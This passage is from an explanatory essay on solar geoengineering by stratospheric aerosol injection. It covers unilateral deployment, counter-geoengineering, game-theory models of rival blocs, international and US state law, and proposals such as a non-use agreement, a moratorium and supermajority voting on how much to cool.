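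Force would be especially risky against Russia, France, Britain or India, which all have nuclear weapons. The superpowers might decide that modest unwanted cooling was not worth such a confrontation.

Horton and colleagues also acknowledge that a country could start small. Any of the ten could run a programme big enough to change the stratosphere measurably worldwide, but small enough for its government to claim that it did no significant harm abroad. This might not alarm the United States or China, so countries outside the ten might also be able to do it without being stopped. Once flights began, governments' attitudes could shift in either direction. Each later increase might look too small to fight over, but several could add up to a programme that the superpowers would have blocked at the outset.

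### Iron, balloons and start-ups

Private actors have already tried to change the environment without asking the rest of the world. In 2012 the American businessman Russ George and a company owned by the village of Old Massett, in Haida Gwaii, dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. They hoped the iron would feed plankton, which would help salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. It was the largest known geoengineering experiment at the time, but far too small to affect the global climate.

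The American company Make Sunsets releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, its co-founder Luke Iseman said that nobody had asked his permission to warm the planet, so "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". Jamieson made a similar point about the poor, who never consented to warming either. But their lack of consent to warming is a poor argument for changing the climate again without consent. Anyone able to launch a balloon could also use Iseman's reasoning, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

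In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore whether private groups could together cool the planet by releasing large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. If each balloon carried 2 kg of sulphur dioxide, 1°C of cooling would take about five billion balloons a year, or 14 million a day. Bigger balloons would reduce the number needed, but governments could find and stop them more easily.

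Stardust, a more ambitious Israeli-American start-up founded in 2023, is developing its own technology for blocking sunlight and published preprints of its research in May 2026, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group that opposes SRM, reports in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that the company has raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, the largest funding round ever for SRM research. It also says that total funding for SRM almost tripled in 2025, and SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) also reports a rapid rise.

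Sixty million dollars is a lot for research, but it would fund a full programme, at $2.25 billion a year, for only about ten days. A billionaire could afford more. Writers on geoengineering call a hypothetical billionaire who does this alone a "greenfinger", after the James Bond villain Goldfinger. Horton and colleagues think such a project is unlikely, because the few companies able to build the aircraft depend on their home governments for money and political support, and would not take on work that those governments opposed.

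The argument seems sound as long as the job needs large, specialised aircraft, though Horton and colleagues allow that an unexpected invention could change this. A company is more likely to matter as a supplier. If it developed and sold a complete system, a government that could never have built one itself might be able to start a programme.

### Whether anyone could do it in secret

Other countries can oppose a programme only if they know about it. In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a country could secretly alter the climates of others. According to the summary in Geoengineering News's *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026), small experiments with negligible effects could stay hidden, but outsiders would detect any programme large enough to have cross-border effects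 well before those effects began.

Civilian satellites can already detect plumes of the gas before it turns into droplets. The aircraft would reveal the programme even if the operators used a particle that the satellites were not designed to detect.

Better instruments could reveal smaller programmes. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, simulated how well a proposed satellite called CAIRT could detect and track very weak injections. CAIRT would look sideways through the atmosphere and measure the infrared radiation that the particles and gases give off.

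Other countries could detect a programme without knowing its purpose. A government could describe its first flights as research, so the small start that Horton and colleagues worry about could happen openly. Detection matters most once countries have agreed on a limit, because governments are more likely to keep to an agreement if they expect to detect cheating by others.

### Cancelling the cooling

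Countries that dislike someone else's programme might try to cancel its effects. Researchers call this counter-geoengineering. Andy Parker, Joshua Horton and David Keith set out the options in 2018, and de Bolle and Kolemen summarise them. A country could add something that warms the planet, or it could disable the particles that are cooling it.

Warming agents are difficult to choose because the most powerful greenhouse gases tend to last a very long time. Sulphur hexafluoride, for example, stays in the air for around 3,000 years, so a country that used it to cancel a few years of spraying would leave the world with extra warming long after the spraying had stopped. Methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years, so de Bolle and Kolemen consider it the most practical choice.

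They use Russia as their example because it produces a lot of natural gas, which is mostly methane, and might gain from a warmer climate through longer growing seasons and an ice-free Arctic shipping route. They also cite a projection that, by the end of the century, warming will reduce Russia's temperature-related deaths by 89 per 100,000 people, or about 128,000 nationwide. The Russian government might therefore present the cooling as an attack on its people and call its response self-defence.

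The programme in the calculation is deliberately modest. It releases 35,000 tonnes of sulphur in its first year and raises the annual release by the same amount each year after that, which offsets about half of the growth in human-caused warming. To cancel the cooling, Russia would have to release an extra 120 million tonnes of methane a year, about a quarter of its gas production. After five years, those releases would still cancel around 90% of the cooling.

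De Bolle and Kolemen's figures cast doubt on their conclusions that cancelling a moderate programme would be cheap and easy, and that moderate geoengineering is not feasible without a global agreement. Even at a low price of $100 per thousand cubic metres, the gas Russia would have to release would be worth over $17 billion a year, about eight times the estimated cost of spraying. The moderate programme would offset only around 0.12 watts per square metre by its fifth year, roughly a tenth of what 1°C of cooling requires. To cancel ten times as much over the same period, Russia would have to release two and a half times its total gas output.

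Their stronger point is that if both sides stopped, the droplets would be gone within a year or two, but much of the methane would still be in the air a decade later. The world would then warm faster than if neither side had done anything, so even a contest that left the temperature unchanged would have added to the warming that the droplets were masking.

The other approach is to neutralise or remove the particles. One idea is to follow the spraying aircraft and release a chemical base into their plumes to neutralise the acid. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2026) used a climate model to test another idea, "scrubbing", in *Efficacy assessment of stratospheric aerosol scrubbing as a counter climate intervention strategy*. Aircraft would release coarse particles of calcite, the mineral in chalk, to make the aerosol particles already in the stratosphere grow larger and fall out sooner. Solar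 Geoengineering Updates (2025) reported that, in an early version of the study, scrubbing removed 30–40% of the aerosol and weakened the cooling by about 30%.

Scrubbing would leave most of the cooling in place, and the operators could respond by spraying more. To make up for a 30% loss, they would need at least 43% more sulphur, and probably more, because larger doses work less efficiently. Opponents would need their own high-altitude aircraft, so few countries could try scrubbing. If opponents succeeded against a programme that masked 3°C of warming, about 0.9°C would return, half of it in the first decade. That would be fast enough to count as a termination shock by Tang and Kemp's threshold, even though the programme was still running.

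### Whether the threat would prevent a contest or start one

A country may decide not to cool the planet if it expects others to cancel the effect. Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz modelled this possibility using game theory in 2019. In their model, counter-geoengineering prevents free driving, but any of three outcomes can replace it: the countries cool and warm the planet against each other, agree that nobody will do either, or cool it together by an agreed amount. The outcome depends on how far apart their preferred temperatures are. Working against each other leaves the countries worse off and joint cooling leaves them better off, while the effect of a ban varies.

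Lehmann's simpler model shows why a contest would be so wasteful. Two blocs of countries choose how much to cool or warm the planet, without knowing the other's plans. Each bloc's loss is:

L = (T* − T)² + z(g₁² + g₂²)

Here T* is the temperature change the bloc wants and T is the change it gets. The amounts of cooling or warming by the two blocs are g₁ and g₂, and z is how risky they think these interventions are. In Lehmann's example, one bloc wants the planet 2 degrees cooler, the other wants it 1 degree warmer, and z is 1. The equations give these losses:

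| | Loss to the bloc that wants cooling | Loss to the bloc that wants warming |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 4 | 1 |
| They act against each other | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| They cooperate to reach the same temperature | 2.8 | 1.8 |

In the contest, the first bloc cools the planet by 1⅔ degrees and the second warms it by 1⅓, so the planet ends up only a third of a degree cooler. Both blocs would have been better off if neither had acted. By working together, they could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the total effort. The second bloc would still prefer a complete ban, so they would need to bargain even if both wanted to avoid the contest.

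Lehmann also asked whether such an agreement would last. A bloc that breaks it gains for one round, but the two blocs then compete in every later round. In this example, a bloc will keep the agreement as long as it gives losses in the next round at least 20% of the weight it gives losses now. If the blocs think geoengineering is four times as risky, the figure rises to 29%. It rises because blocs that fear geoengineering would do less of it in a contest, which makes the threat of a contest a weaker punishment.

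The effect is small, since the required weight never exceeds a third, however large z becomes. Most governments would meet that requirement if a round lasted a year. They might not if a breach took decades to discover, and Lehmann accepts that undetected cheating would radically change the incentives. He also finds that stability doesn't depend on how far apart the blocs' preferences are, but this result is fragile because it requires both sides to see the same risk.

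Two blocs are also easier to organise than nearly 200 countries. Andreoni modelled coalitions that run SAI programmes and found a trade-off between a programme's effectiveness and its coalition's stability. Coalition members may therefore not keep supporting the programme that works best for the climate.

Counter-geoengineering can deter other countries only if they believe the threat. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt of copper wires by launching needles in the opposite direction, and the United States correctly judged that it was bluffing. A threat to spend a quarter of a country's gas income might be no more convincing. Some political scientists accept that counter-geoengineering could make countries less likely to act alone, but fear it would encourage brinkmanship, in which each side takes growing risks hoping the other will give way first.

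A dispute between the United States and China would be the most dangerous, because each could run a programme alone, and Horton and colleagues think nobody can predict which would prevail. They consider a war over SAI alone unlikely, but think the new aircraft and remote airbases could help to trigger one by aggravating existing quarrels over trade, technology and military power. A nuclear war between the two countries would probably kill far more people than any cooling either is likely to choose.

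## What existing law forbids

No treaty deals specifically with stratospheric aerosol injection, so lawyers have to work from rules made for war, pollution and wildlife. The main treaty against environmental warfare covers only hostile acts. Governments also have a more general duty that covers harm they ought to foresee, whether or not they intend it. Three American states have gone further and banned attempts to change the weather or climate, even if nobody is hurt.

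### The treaty against environmental warfare

The United Nations' Environmental Modification Convention (1977), usually called ENMOD, grew out of the reaction to Operation Popeye and came into force in October 1978. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, counted 78 parties in November 2024, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Britain. France, which has the industry to build aircraft for stratospheric aerosol injection, has not joined.

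Parties to the Environmental Modification Convention promise not to engage in "military or any other hostile use of environmental modification techniques" to destroy, damage or injure another party. The treaty defines these techniques as any method of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", and it counts living things, rocks, water and air as part of the Earth.

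According to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ban applies only if the use meets all of these conditions:

- it has a hostile purpose;
- it causes destruction, damage or injury to another party;
- its effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

Damage need only be widespread, long-lasting or severe, and the negotiators set a low threshold for each. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. "Severe" covers any significant disruption or damage to people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other property. An SAI programme would affect the whole surface of the Earth, about a million times the area needed to count as widespread.

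The negotiators also listed examples of what such techniques might cause, including changes in climate patterns, ocean currents and the ozone layer. They agreed that any of these, if caused by hostile use, could reasonably be expected to pass the threshold. These interpretations are in the negotiating record but not in the treaty. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), attempts to clarify or remove the threshold during the original talks and at later conferences never won consensus. The treaty might still permit a small attack, such as seeding the clouds over one valley for an afternoon.

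ENMOD must not "hinder" peaceful uses of environmental modification, and its parties promise to exchange scientific information about them. But the negotiators recorded that the treaty does not settle whether a particular peaceful use is lawful under other rules.

### A hostile programme, a failed one and ordinary emissions

| ENMOD's conditions | SAI meant to ruin a rival's harvests | Peaceful SAI that causes a drought abroad | Ordinary carbon emissions |
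|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation of natural processes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Hostile use, as the means of doing harm | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearly forbidden | Yes, if the rival is a party | No | No |

Only the hostile programme is clearly illegal under ENMOD. The treaty also forbids parties to assist or encourage such an attack, so a country that knowingly supplied the aircraft would also violate it. Each party must prevent violations anywhere under its control, which would include an attack launched from its territory by a private group.

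ENMOD still leaves some hostile acts uncovered. It protects only countries that have joined it, and well over 100 have not. A government could attack one of those and describe the damage to everyone else as a side effect. The treaty also has no provision on threats, so it would be hard to accuse a state of a breach for threatening to stop a cooling programme unless others gave in to its demands. Stopping the cooling flights might not count as manipulating a natural process, since it would end a manipulation.

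The most disputed case is the peaceful programme that causes a drought. Martin and Moore think that SAI would certainly fit the definition of an environmental modification technique, and that the damage could be large enough for the treaty to apply. They also think a country that lost its rain could plausibly call the spraying hostile if the operator had gone ahead despite widespread objections. But the treaty bans techniques used "as the means" of doing damage, which suggests that the operator must intend the damage. The drought would be a side effect of lowering the temperature, and Martin and Moore doubt that even reckless disregard for the victims would be enough to breach the treaty.

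This resembles the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people seek from harm they only foresee. ENMOD makes that moral distinction a legal one. By contrast, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 agreement on the conduct of war, also covers foreseen damage. It prohibits methods of warfare that are intended, or "may be expected", to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. However, the damage must meet all three descriptions, and the rule applies only to methods of warfare, so it would not cover a peacetime cooling programme either.

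Ordinary emissions are furthest from what ENMOD bans, because people burn fuel deliberately but not to manipulate the climate. Some commentators have suggested that governments that keep emitting are reckless enough for ENMOD to apply. That reading would have to overcome the same objection about intent, and it is even harder to call a country hostile for running power stations than for spraying the stratosphere despite its neighbours' protests.

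### How a country could complain

A country that suspected an attack could first ask the UN Secretary-General for a committee of experts, which the Secretary-General must convene within a month. Any party may appoint a member. The committee can establish facts and give expert opinions, but it does not vote on matters of substance, so its report would include every view its members presented. In a dispute over a failed monsoon, the report might only record that the two sides' scientists disagreed.

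The country could also complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it had. The Council may then investigate, and all parties must cooperate with an investigation. If the Council decides that a country has been harmed, or is likely to be, the other parties must help that country when it asks. A country could therefore get help before the damage was done, for example if satellites had detected a fleet spraying over one hemisphere.

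The Council's five permanent members can usually veto its decisions, which weakens this procedure. Horton and colleagues estimate that ten countries could build the aircraft themselves, and all five permanent members are among them. The procedure would therefore be most useful against the countries least likely to be able to mount an attack.

Governments have shown little interest in strengthening the treaty. The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. At the second, they agreed that hostile use of herbicides could count as environmental modification, so the ban is not limited to futuristic techniques. In 2013 the UN asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference, and fewer than ten said yes, according to the ICRC.

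### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary international law, which binds countries because they generally accept it as law, also covers activities that have no hostile purpose. It requires a government not to allow activities on its territory to do significant environmental damage to other countries. The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Canada whose fumes of sulphur dioxide, the gas most SAI proposals would use, damaged property in the United States. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

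In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this duty to climate change in an opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. It held that countries can breach the duty by contributing to a combined danger, even if it is difficult to work out each one's share. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, and that climate change was too cumulative and global to count. The opinion is not binding, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance.

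The court described the duty as one of "due diligence". A government does not have to guarantee that no harm will happen, but it must use all the means reasonably available to prevent it. This includes:

- making and enforcing suitable laws for both public bodies and private companies;
- seeking out the scientific information needed to judge the danger;
- assessing the risks;
- notifying and consulting other countries where appropriate.

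The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm. For climate change, the court called it "stringent".

The opinion concerns greenhouse gases, so the court did not decide whether SAI is lawful. It briefly observed that sharing technical knowledge makes a measure against climate change less likely to endanger other countries. That remark applies more directly to carbon removal than to SAI, because it concerns mitigation and adaptation, and the court defined mitigation as reducing emissions or increasing the natural absorption of greenhouse gases. But the general duty covers environmental harm of every kind, and the reasoning about global risks fits SAI well.

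This duty applies when a government could foresee a significant risk, whether or not it wanted to change the climate. An oil-producing country and a country that sprayed the stratosphere would both have to take the danger to others seriously, although their positions under ENMOD would be very different.

Martin and Moore argue that a government running a peaceful SAI programme would breach the duty if it started without assessing the effects abroad, if it found a risk and went ahead over other countries' objections, or if the harm then occurred. The court's wording is more lenient on the last point, because a government that took every reasonable precaution would not necessarily be at fault for a drought that followed. But almost any precaution would be reasonable to expect for a programme that might disrupt the rains on which hundreds of millions of people depend.

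The duty is much weaker as a way of stopping a programme. Martin and Moore point out that countries have usually invoked it after the damage, and that there is little precedent for using it to block a project. Courts are also reluctant to order a halt before they have heard the full case. Once the damage was done, the injured country would have to prove that the spraying caused its loss. This could make SAI harder to challenge than emissions in one respect. The court accepted the evidence that greenhouse gases are causing significant harm, but scientists might be unable to say whether a particular programme had shifted a particular monsoon.

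### Caution without a clear ban

Environmental law also contains a precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. Opponents of SAI say that its uncertain side effects are a reason not to start. Supporters reply that warming is also dangerous, so uncertainty about SAI should not delay a response to warming. Martin and Moore find the opponents' reading more faithful to the principle but accept that reasonable people disagree. Because both sides can invoke the principle, it will not settle the question in a crisis.

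The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, came closer to singling out deliberate change in its 2021 draft guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, which say that activities aimed at "intentional large-scale modification of the atmosphere" should proceed only with prudence and caution, and subject to international law. This would cover SAI, while ordinary emissions fall under the guidelines' general provisions on pollution. The provision on intentional change only recommends care, and Martin and Moore regard parts of the guidelines as aspirations rather than existing law.

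The main climate treaties do not mention geoengineering. The UN's 1992 climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases and prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", which opponents could say describes SAI itself. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets temperature limits that supporters could say SAI would help to meet. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out many ozone-destroying chemicals, does not cover sulphur dioxide, and the European-led treaties on sulphur pollution deal with emissions near the ground.

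### The Biological Diversity decision

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity made the broadest international statement on geoengineering. They recommended that governments allow no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until scientists had adequately studied the risks and benefits. The recommendation exempts small-scale research in controlled settings. It would cover a full SAI programme, because changing sunlight and rainfall across the planet would affect wildlife almost everywhere.

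The decision is non-binding guidance, although people sometimes call it a moratorium. The United States is not a party to the convention. Two years after the decision, the parties described the existing rules as "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

The decision still has some practical influence. A government that ignored it would have to explain why it was acting against advice that nearly every country had accepted, and opponents could cite the decision as evidence of what a careful government would do. But its condition depends on the state of the science, so if research showed that a programme would protect more species than it harmed, supporters could use the same text to argue for going ahead.

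### The London Protocol and the ocean

Governments have written more precise rules for the sea. In 2008, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, decided that they should not allow ocean fertilisation except as legitimate scientific research. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the parties treated large-scale fertilisation as a form of dumping, but research could be exempt if it met certain requirements.

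In 2013 the parties adopted an amendment to make this approach binding and let them extend it to other methods. According to *Marine geoengineering*, by the UN shipping agency IMO, the amendment defines marine geoengineering as deliberately manipulating natural processes in the sea in a way that could do damage, especially if the effects might be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The wording closely resembles ENMOD's, but the amendment does not require a hostile purpose, so a company that wanted only to feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide would still need permission.

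The amendment applies only to the activities it lists. The parties have so far listed only ocean fertilisation, which governments could permit for research after a risk assessment, so the amendment as it stands would not cover SAI. The parties are considering other methods, including some that reflect sunlight.

The amendment is not in force. By 2025, nine countries had accepted it: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the protocol's fifty-odd parties, so after 12 years it had about a quarter of the acceptances required. The IMO reports that in 2025 the parties drew up a plan to win more ratifications.

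Until the amendment enters into force, the earlier resolutions continue to apply, as the parties to the London Protocol (2013) confirmed when they adopted it. Those resolutions did not stop Russ George and the Haida company from fertilising part of the Pacific in 2012, four years after the parties had said that such projects should not go ahead without proper research controls.

### Bans by countries and states

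National law can apply directly to private operators. In January 2023, Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after the founder of Make Sunsets had released sulphur dioxide from balloons there without permission. The announcement stated a policy but did not enact a law.

Tennessee passed the first US state ban in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in June 2025, according to E&E News' *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, July 2026) still counted only these three. By then, lawmakers in 38 states had introduced 133 bills against SRM, weather modification or both since 2023, but the vast majority had failed to become law.

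Florida's law, the harshest, bans releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight, and some violations are felonies with fines of up to $100,000. Hester and Segall call Tennessee's ban criminal, but E&E News says that only Florida's creates a criminal offence. A bill in Iowa would have set a prison sentence of up to five years for deliberately altering the environment to change the weather or climate.

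These measures restrict deliberate changes to the environment. A Florida power station may release sulphur dioxide within its pollution permit as a by-product of generating electricity, but someone who releases a few kilograms from a balloon to cool the planet may be committing a felony, even though the balloon would do far less damage. The law would be penalising the purpose of the release rather than its harm, though a state might still have reason to stop it, since a small release can be the start of a larger programme.

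Hester and Segall think the bans are too broad. Many of the bills do not distinguish SRM from cloud seeding, which several states use to increase water supplies, and some could theoretically apply to a researcher running a climate model. Some of the support for the bans comes from the false belief, held by about 10% of Americans, that ordinary aircraft trails contain secretly released chemicals. Florida now requires public airports to report aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, but by July 2026 it had documented no violations. Hester and Segall also argue that a state with a blanket ban loses the chance to require monitoring and disclosure from people who would otherwise apply for permission.

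Their preferred alternative is a permit system. The Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska, which has just under 60,000 people, adopted one on 20 October 2026, after a company surprised residents by testing cloud seeding near the town of Homer. Anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there must disclose the plan and get permission or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), which Segall also wrote, calls this the first law of its kind in the world. Many western states already license cloud seeding, but the borough's law is new because it also covers experiments meant to affect the whole climate.

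Since 1972, American federal law has required operators to report weather modification to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but the agency cannot forbid it. A government audit in February 2026 estimated that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error. Hester and Segall say that no federal agency has clear authority over SRM research or deployment.

State and local laws could stop a balloon company or a university experiment. They would do little to stop a catastrophic programme, because a state cannot control foreign aircraft whose droplets drift over it and generally cannot block a federal programme.

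### Whether weak law could lead to force

Martin and Moore argue that these gaps could help turn a cooling programme into a war. In outline:

1. Worsening heat, and anger at rich countries for failing to cut emissions enough or provide the money they promised, push a vulnerable country to start SAI alone.
2. Existing law does little to stop it.
3. Other governments see the programme as a threat to their national security. Many already regard climate change as one, and countries have long fought over water.
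4. Some of them consider using force, with or without the Security Council's approval.
5. The law on the use of force is too weak to hold them back.

They describe war as a plausible and neglected danger, not an inevitable result.

The UN Charter allows a country to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Spraying sulphur is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. A government that expected the spraying to make its monsoon fail, and wanted to stop it by force, would therefore have to stretch the meaning of self-defence, persuade a Council in which the operator or an ally might hold a veto, or break the law. Existing law is also too weak to keep the operator from starting, and it would leave opponents without a good peaceful remedy because they would have no reliable way to get a court to stop the flights.

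Horton argued that the danger of countries acting alone is largely a myth, because governments share an interest in cooperating on geoengineering and would mainly disagree about the details. Martin and Moore reply that some governments may not want any cooling, so the common interest may not exist. They add that a small country might start a programme it could not sustain, expecting others to take it over to avoid a termination shock. This tactic would work only once the programme was masking a lot of warming.

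The argument's legal steps are stronger than its claim that alarm would lead to war. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years after the 1963 treaty, and opponents did not attack their test sites. No country has bombed another's power stations because of global warming either, although the law has restrained emitters only weakly.

Force could be more tempting against SAI than against emissions because SAI would have an identifiable operator and a limited number of aircraft and airbases. An attack early in the programme could end the cooling before it had masked much warming, whereas no airstrike could stop global warming. But governments could usually try sanctions first, and Horton and colleagues expect economic pressure to make even India give in. Force would be more likely where such pressure failed, above all against another great power, where it would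 also be most dangerous.

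## Proposals to restrain or control geoengineering

Existing law would not stop a peaceful SAI programme, so campaigners, economists and scientists have proposed new restraints, ranging from a permanent ban to engineering standards. A ban might stop a well-meaning government from making a terrible mistake, but an attacker would ignore it. An engineering standard could make a programme safer without determining who may start one.

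### The Non-Use Agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics called for an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would promise to:

- spend no public money on developing the technology;
- ban outdoor experiments;
- refuse to grant patents;
- never deploy SRM, even if somebody else had developed it;
- oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies.

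More than 600 academics support the proposed non-use agreement, according to *Precaution Means Non-Use*, the campaigners' response to UNEP. Erbach's European Parliament briefing, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026), reports that all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for such an agreement in July 2025.

The campaigners believe that today's international institutions could not govern planetary cooling fairly, so they want to stop it during the years of preparation, before anyone has a fleet of aircraft. If they succeeded, there would be no masked warming that could return suddenly if the cooling stopped, and no aircraft for a hostile regime to seize. Not every country would need to take part, since only about ten could build the aircraft themselves. Germany, one of the ten, already rules out SRM as a climate policy and funds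 no research into it.

The agreement would achieve much less if the other nine stayed out. The campaigners cite the treaties against landmines and biological weapons as precedents, but both have serious weaknesses. The United States, China, Russia and India never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries, including Finland, decided to leave it because they felt threatened by Russia. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Nobody could hide an SAI fleet that way, so open withdrawal is the greater danger. A government whose people were dying in heatwaves might leave a non-use agreement to protect them, much as Finland left the landmine treaty to defend itself.

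Refusing patents would put off investors, but it could also encourage secrecy among inventors who carried on, because inventors must publish the details of an invention to patent it.

### Whether precaution rules out research

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues set out the legal case for non-use in the journal *Earth System Governance* in November 2026. The University of Amsterdam's summary, also called *Precaution Means Non-Use*, gives the main steps:

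1. Governments must take care not to cause serious environmental harm, and precaution is part of that duty.
2. Precaution normally restrains a dangerous activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. No small test can show what SRM would do to the climate. Only a full programme could, and it would expose people to the very risks it was meant to assess.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain the evidence safely, so governments should commit themselves not to develop, test outdoors or deploy SRM. Ordinary climate research could continue.

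Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also argue that more knowledge would not solve some of the problems. We cannot use a better climate model to decide who should control the world's temperature, and inviting poor countries to take part in research does not give them the power to refuse geoengineering.

The third step is mostly right. Even scientists at Stardust, the start-up that hopes to sell SAI to governments, accept that small experiments cannot reveal its effects on the climate. But such experiments can test whether a particle destroys ozone, for example, and the result might be a good reason to abandon it. A programme could also start small and grow slowly. That would limit the harm from a mistake, although natural variations in the weather might hide the programme's effects for decades.

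The second step is more doubtful, because warming is dangerous too. In their response to UNEP, the campaigners say that applying precaution includes weighing the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. But they reject comparisons between the risks of SRM and those of warming as a reason to experiment, and say the dangers of warming are an argument for cutting emissions. That would be sound advice if a single government could cut global emissions, but none can. According to Erbach, the world is on course for 2.4°C of warming even if every country carries out its national plan. Any assessment of inaction has to include the harm from that warming.

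### Research under a moratorium

Many people who study SRM doubt that anyone should ever use it but still want more research, according to Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023). One of their arguments is that a desperate government might start SAI anyway, and would be more likely to make a disastrous mistake if nobody had studied it properly.

Opponents reply that research makes deployment more likely. Outdoor experiments require special aircraft or particles, which a government or company could later use on a larger scale. The French Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on deployment and opposed research into specific SRM methods, because it feared that such work would make the idea seem normal and discourage emissions cuts. On the fear about emissions cuts, Erbach cites one experiment in which almost 2,300 people learned about SRM without changing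 their behaviour or their stated views on climate policy. This is reassuring about individuals, but emissions depend heavily on governments and fuel companies, which have more to gain from delay.

In December 2024, the European Union's chief scientific advisers took a middle position, recommending an EU-wide moratorium on using SRM while allowing research to continue under ethical safeguards. Under their proposal, the EU would also negotiate global rules and argue against deployment in those talks, and scientists would reassess the evidence every five to ten years. Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say* notes that the recommendations left room for limited outdoor research.

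European governments have since adopted part of this advice. In its *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), the Council of the European Union called for close monitoring of SRM projects and a moratorium on deployment, and promised to keep discussing how to govern research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, welcomed the decision in *From moratorium to mandate* as a timely response to companies that plan to sell the technology.

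A moratorium keeps the option of using SRM open, which is both its main advantage over a ban and its main weakness. Scientists could learn more before anyone had to decide whether to use SRM, but a government could call an early deployment "research". The moratorium would therefore need a clear upper limit on experiments. It would also need a rule for when it ends, since a deadline alone might encourage companies to have aircraft ready by that date.

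### Voting on how much to cool

Weitzman, who named the free-driver problem, proposed in 2015 that countries should set the amount of cooling by a supermajority vote. In a simple version, they would start at zero and vote on one small increase after another until an increase failed to win the required share of votes. That share is:

s = b / (a + b)

Here a is the harm a country suffers for each degree of cooling it wants but does not get, and b is the harm for each degree it gets but does not want. If the two harms are equal, a bare majority is enough to increase cooling. If too much cooling is twice as bad as too little, an increase needs two-thirds of the votes, and if it is nine times as bad, an increase needs 90%.

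Suppose five equal countries want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5°C of cooling, and that too much is twice as bad as too little, so a is 1 and b is 2:

| Cooling | Countries that want more | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5.5 |
| 0.5°C | 60% | 4.5 |
| 1°C | 40% | 5 |
| 1.5°C | 20% | 7 |
| 2.5°C | None | 14 |

The first half-degree passes with 80% of the votes. The next increase gets only 60% and fails, so the countries stop at 0.5°C, the level that does the least total harm. Under a simple majority rule, they would have gone to 1°C. With no rule, the country that wanted the most could impose 2.5°C and cause about three times as much harm.

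This method also gives countries little reason to exaggerate. If they averaged their preferences, they would choose 1.1°C, and the keenest country could raise that to 2.6°C by claiming to want 10°C. Under Weitzman's rule, its vote would count the same whatever it claimed.

The countries would first have to agree on how to count votes. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, the 65 smallest could block a two-thirds majority, although they have only about 1% of the world's people. If votes were weighted by population, India and China together could block it. Governments would also disagree about how bad too much cooling is, and therefore about what share of votes to require.

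If continued cooling required two-thirds support, a change of government in a few countries could force a sharp cut and cause a termination shock, so the rules would also have to limit how fast the cooling could change. Above all, somebody would have to enforce the result, because a country that could act alone before the vote could still do so after losing it.

### Clubs of states

A small group of powerful countries might reach agreement on geoengineering more easily than the whole UN, and could enforce it against most outsiders. If the group's members shared the aircraft and airbases, the programme would also be harder to interrupt or take over.

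One objection to a club is that it would serve its members. In a 2013 model by Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira, countries had an incentive to form the smallest coalition strong enough to deploy SRM and to exclude those that wanted a different amount of cooling. The usual difficulty with emissions agreements is the opposite, persuading enough countries to join.

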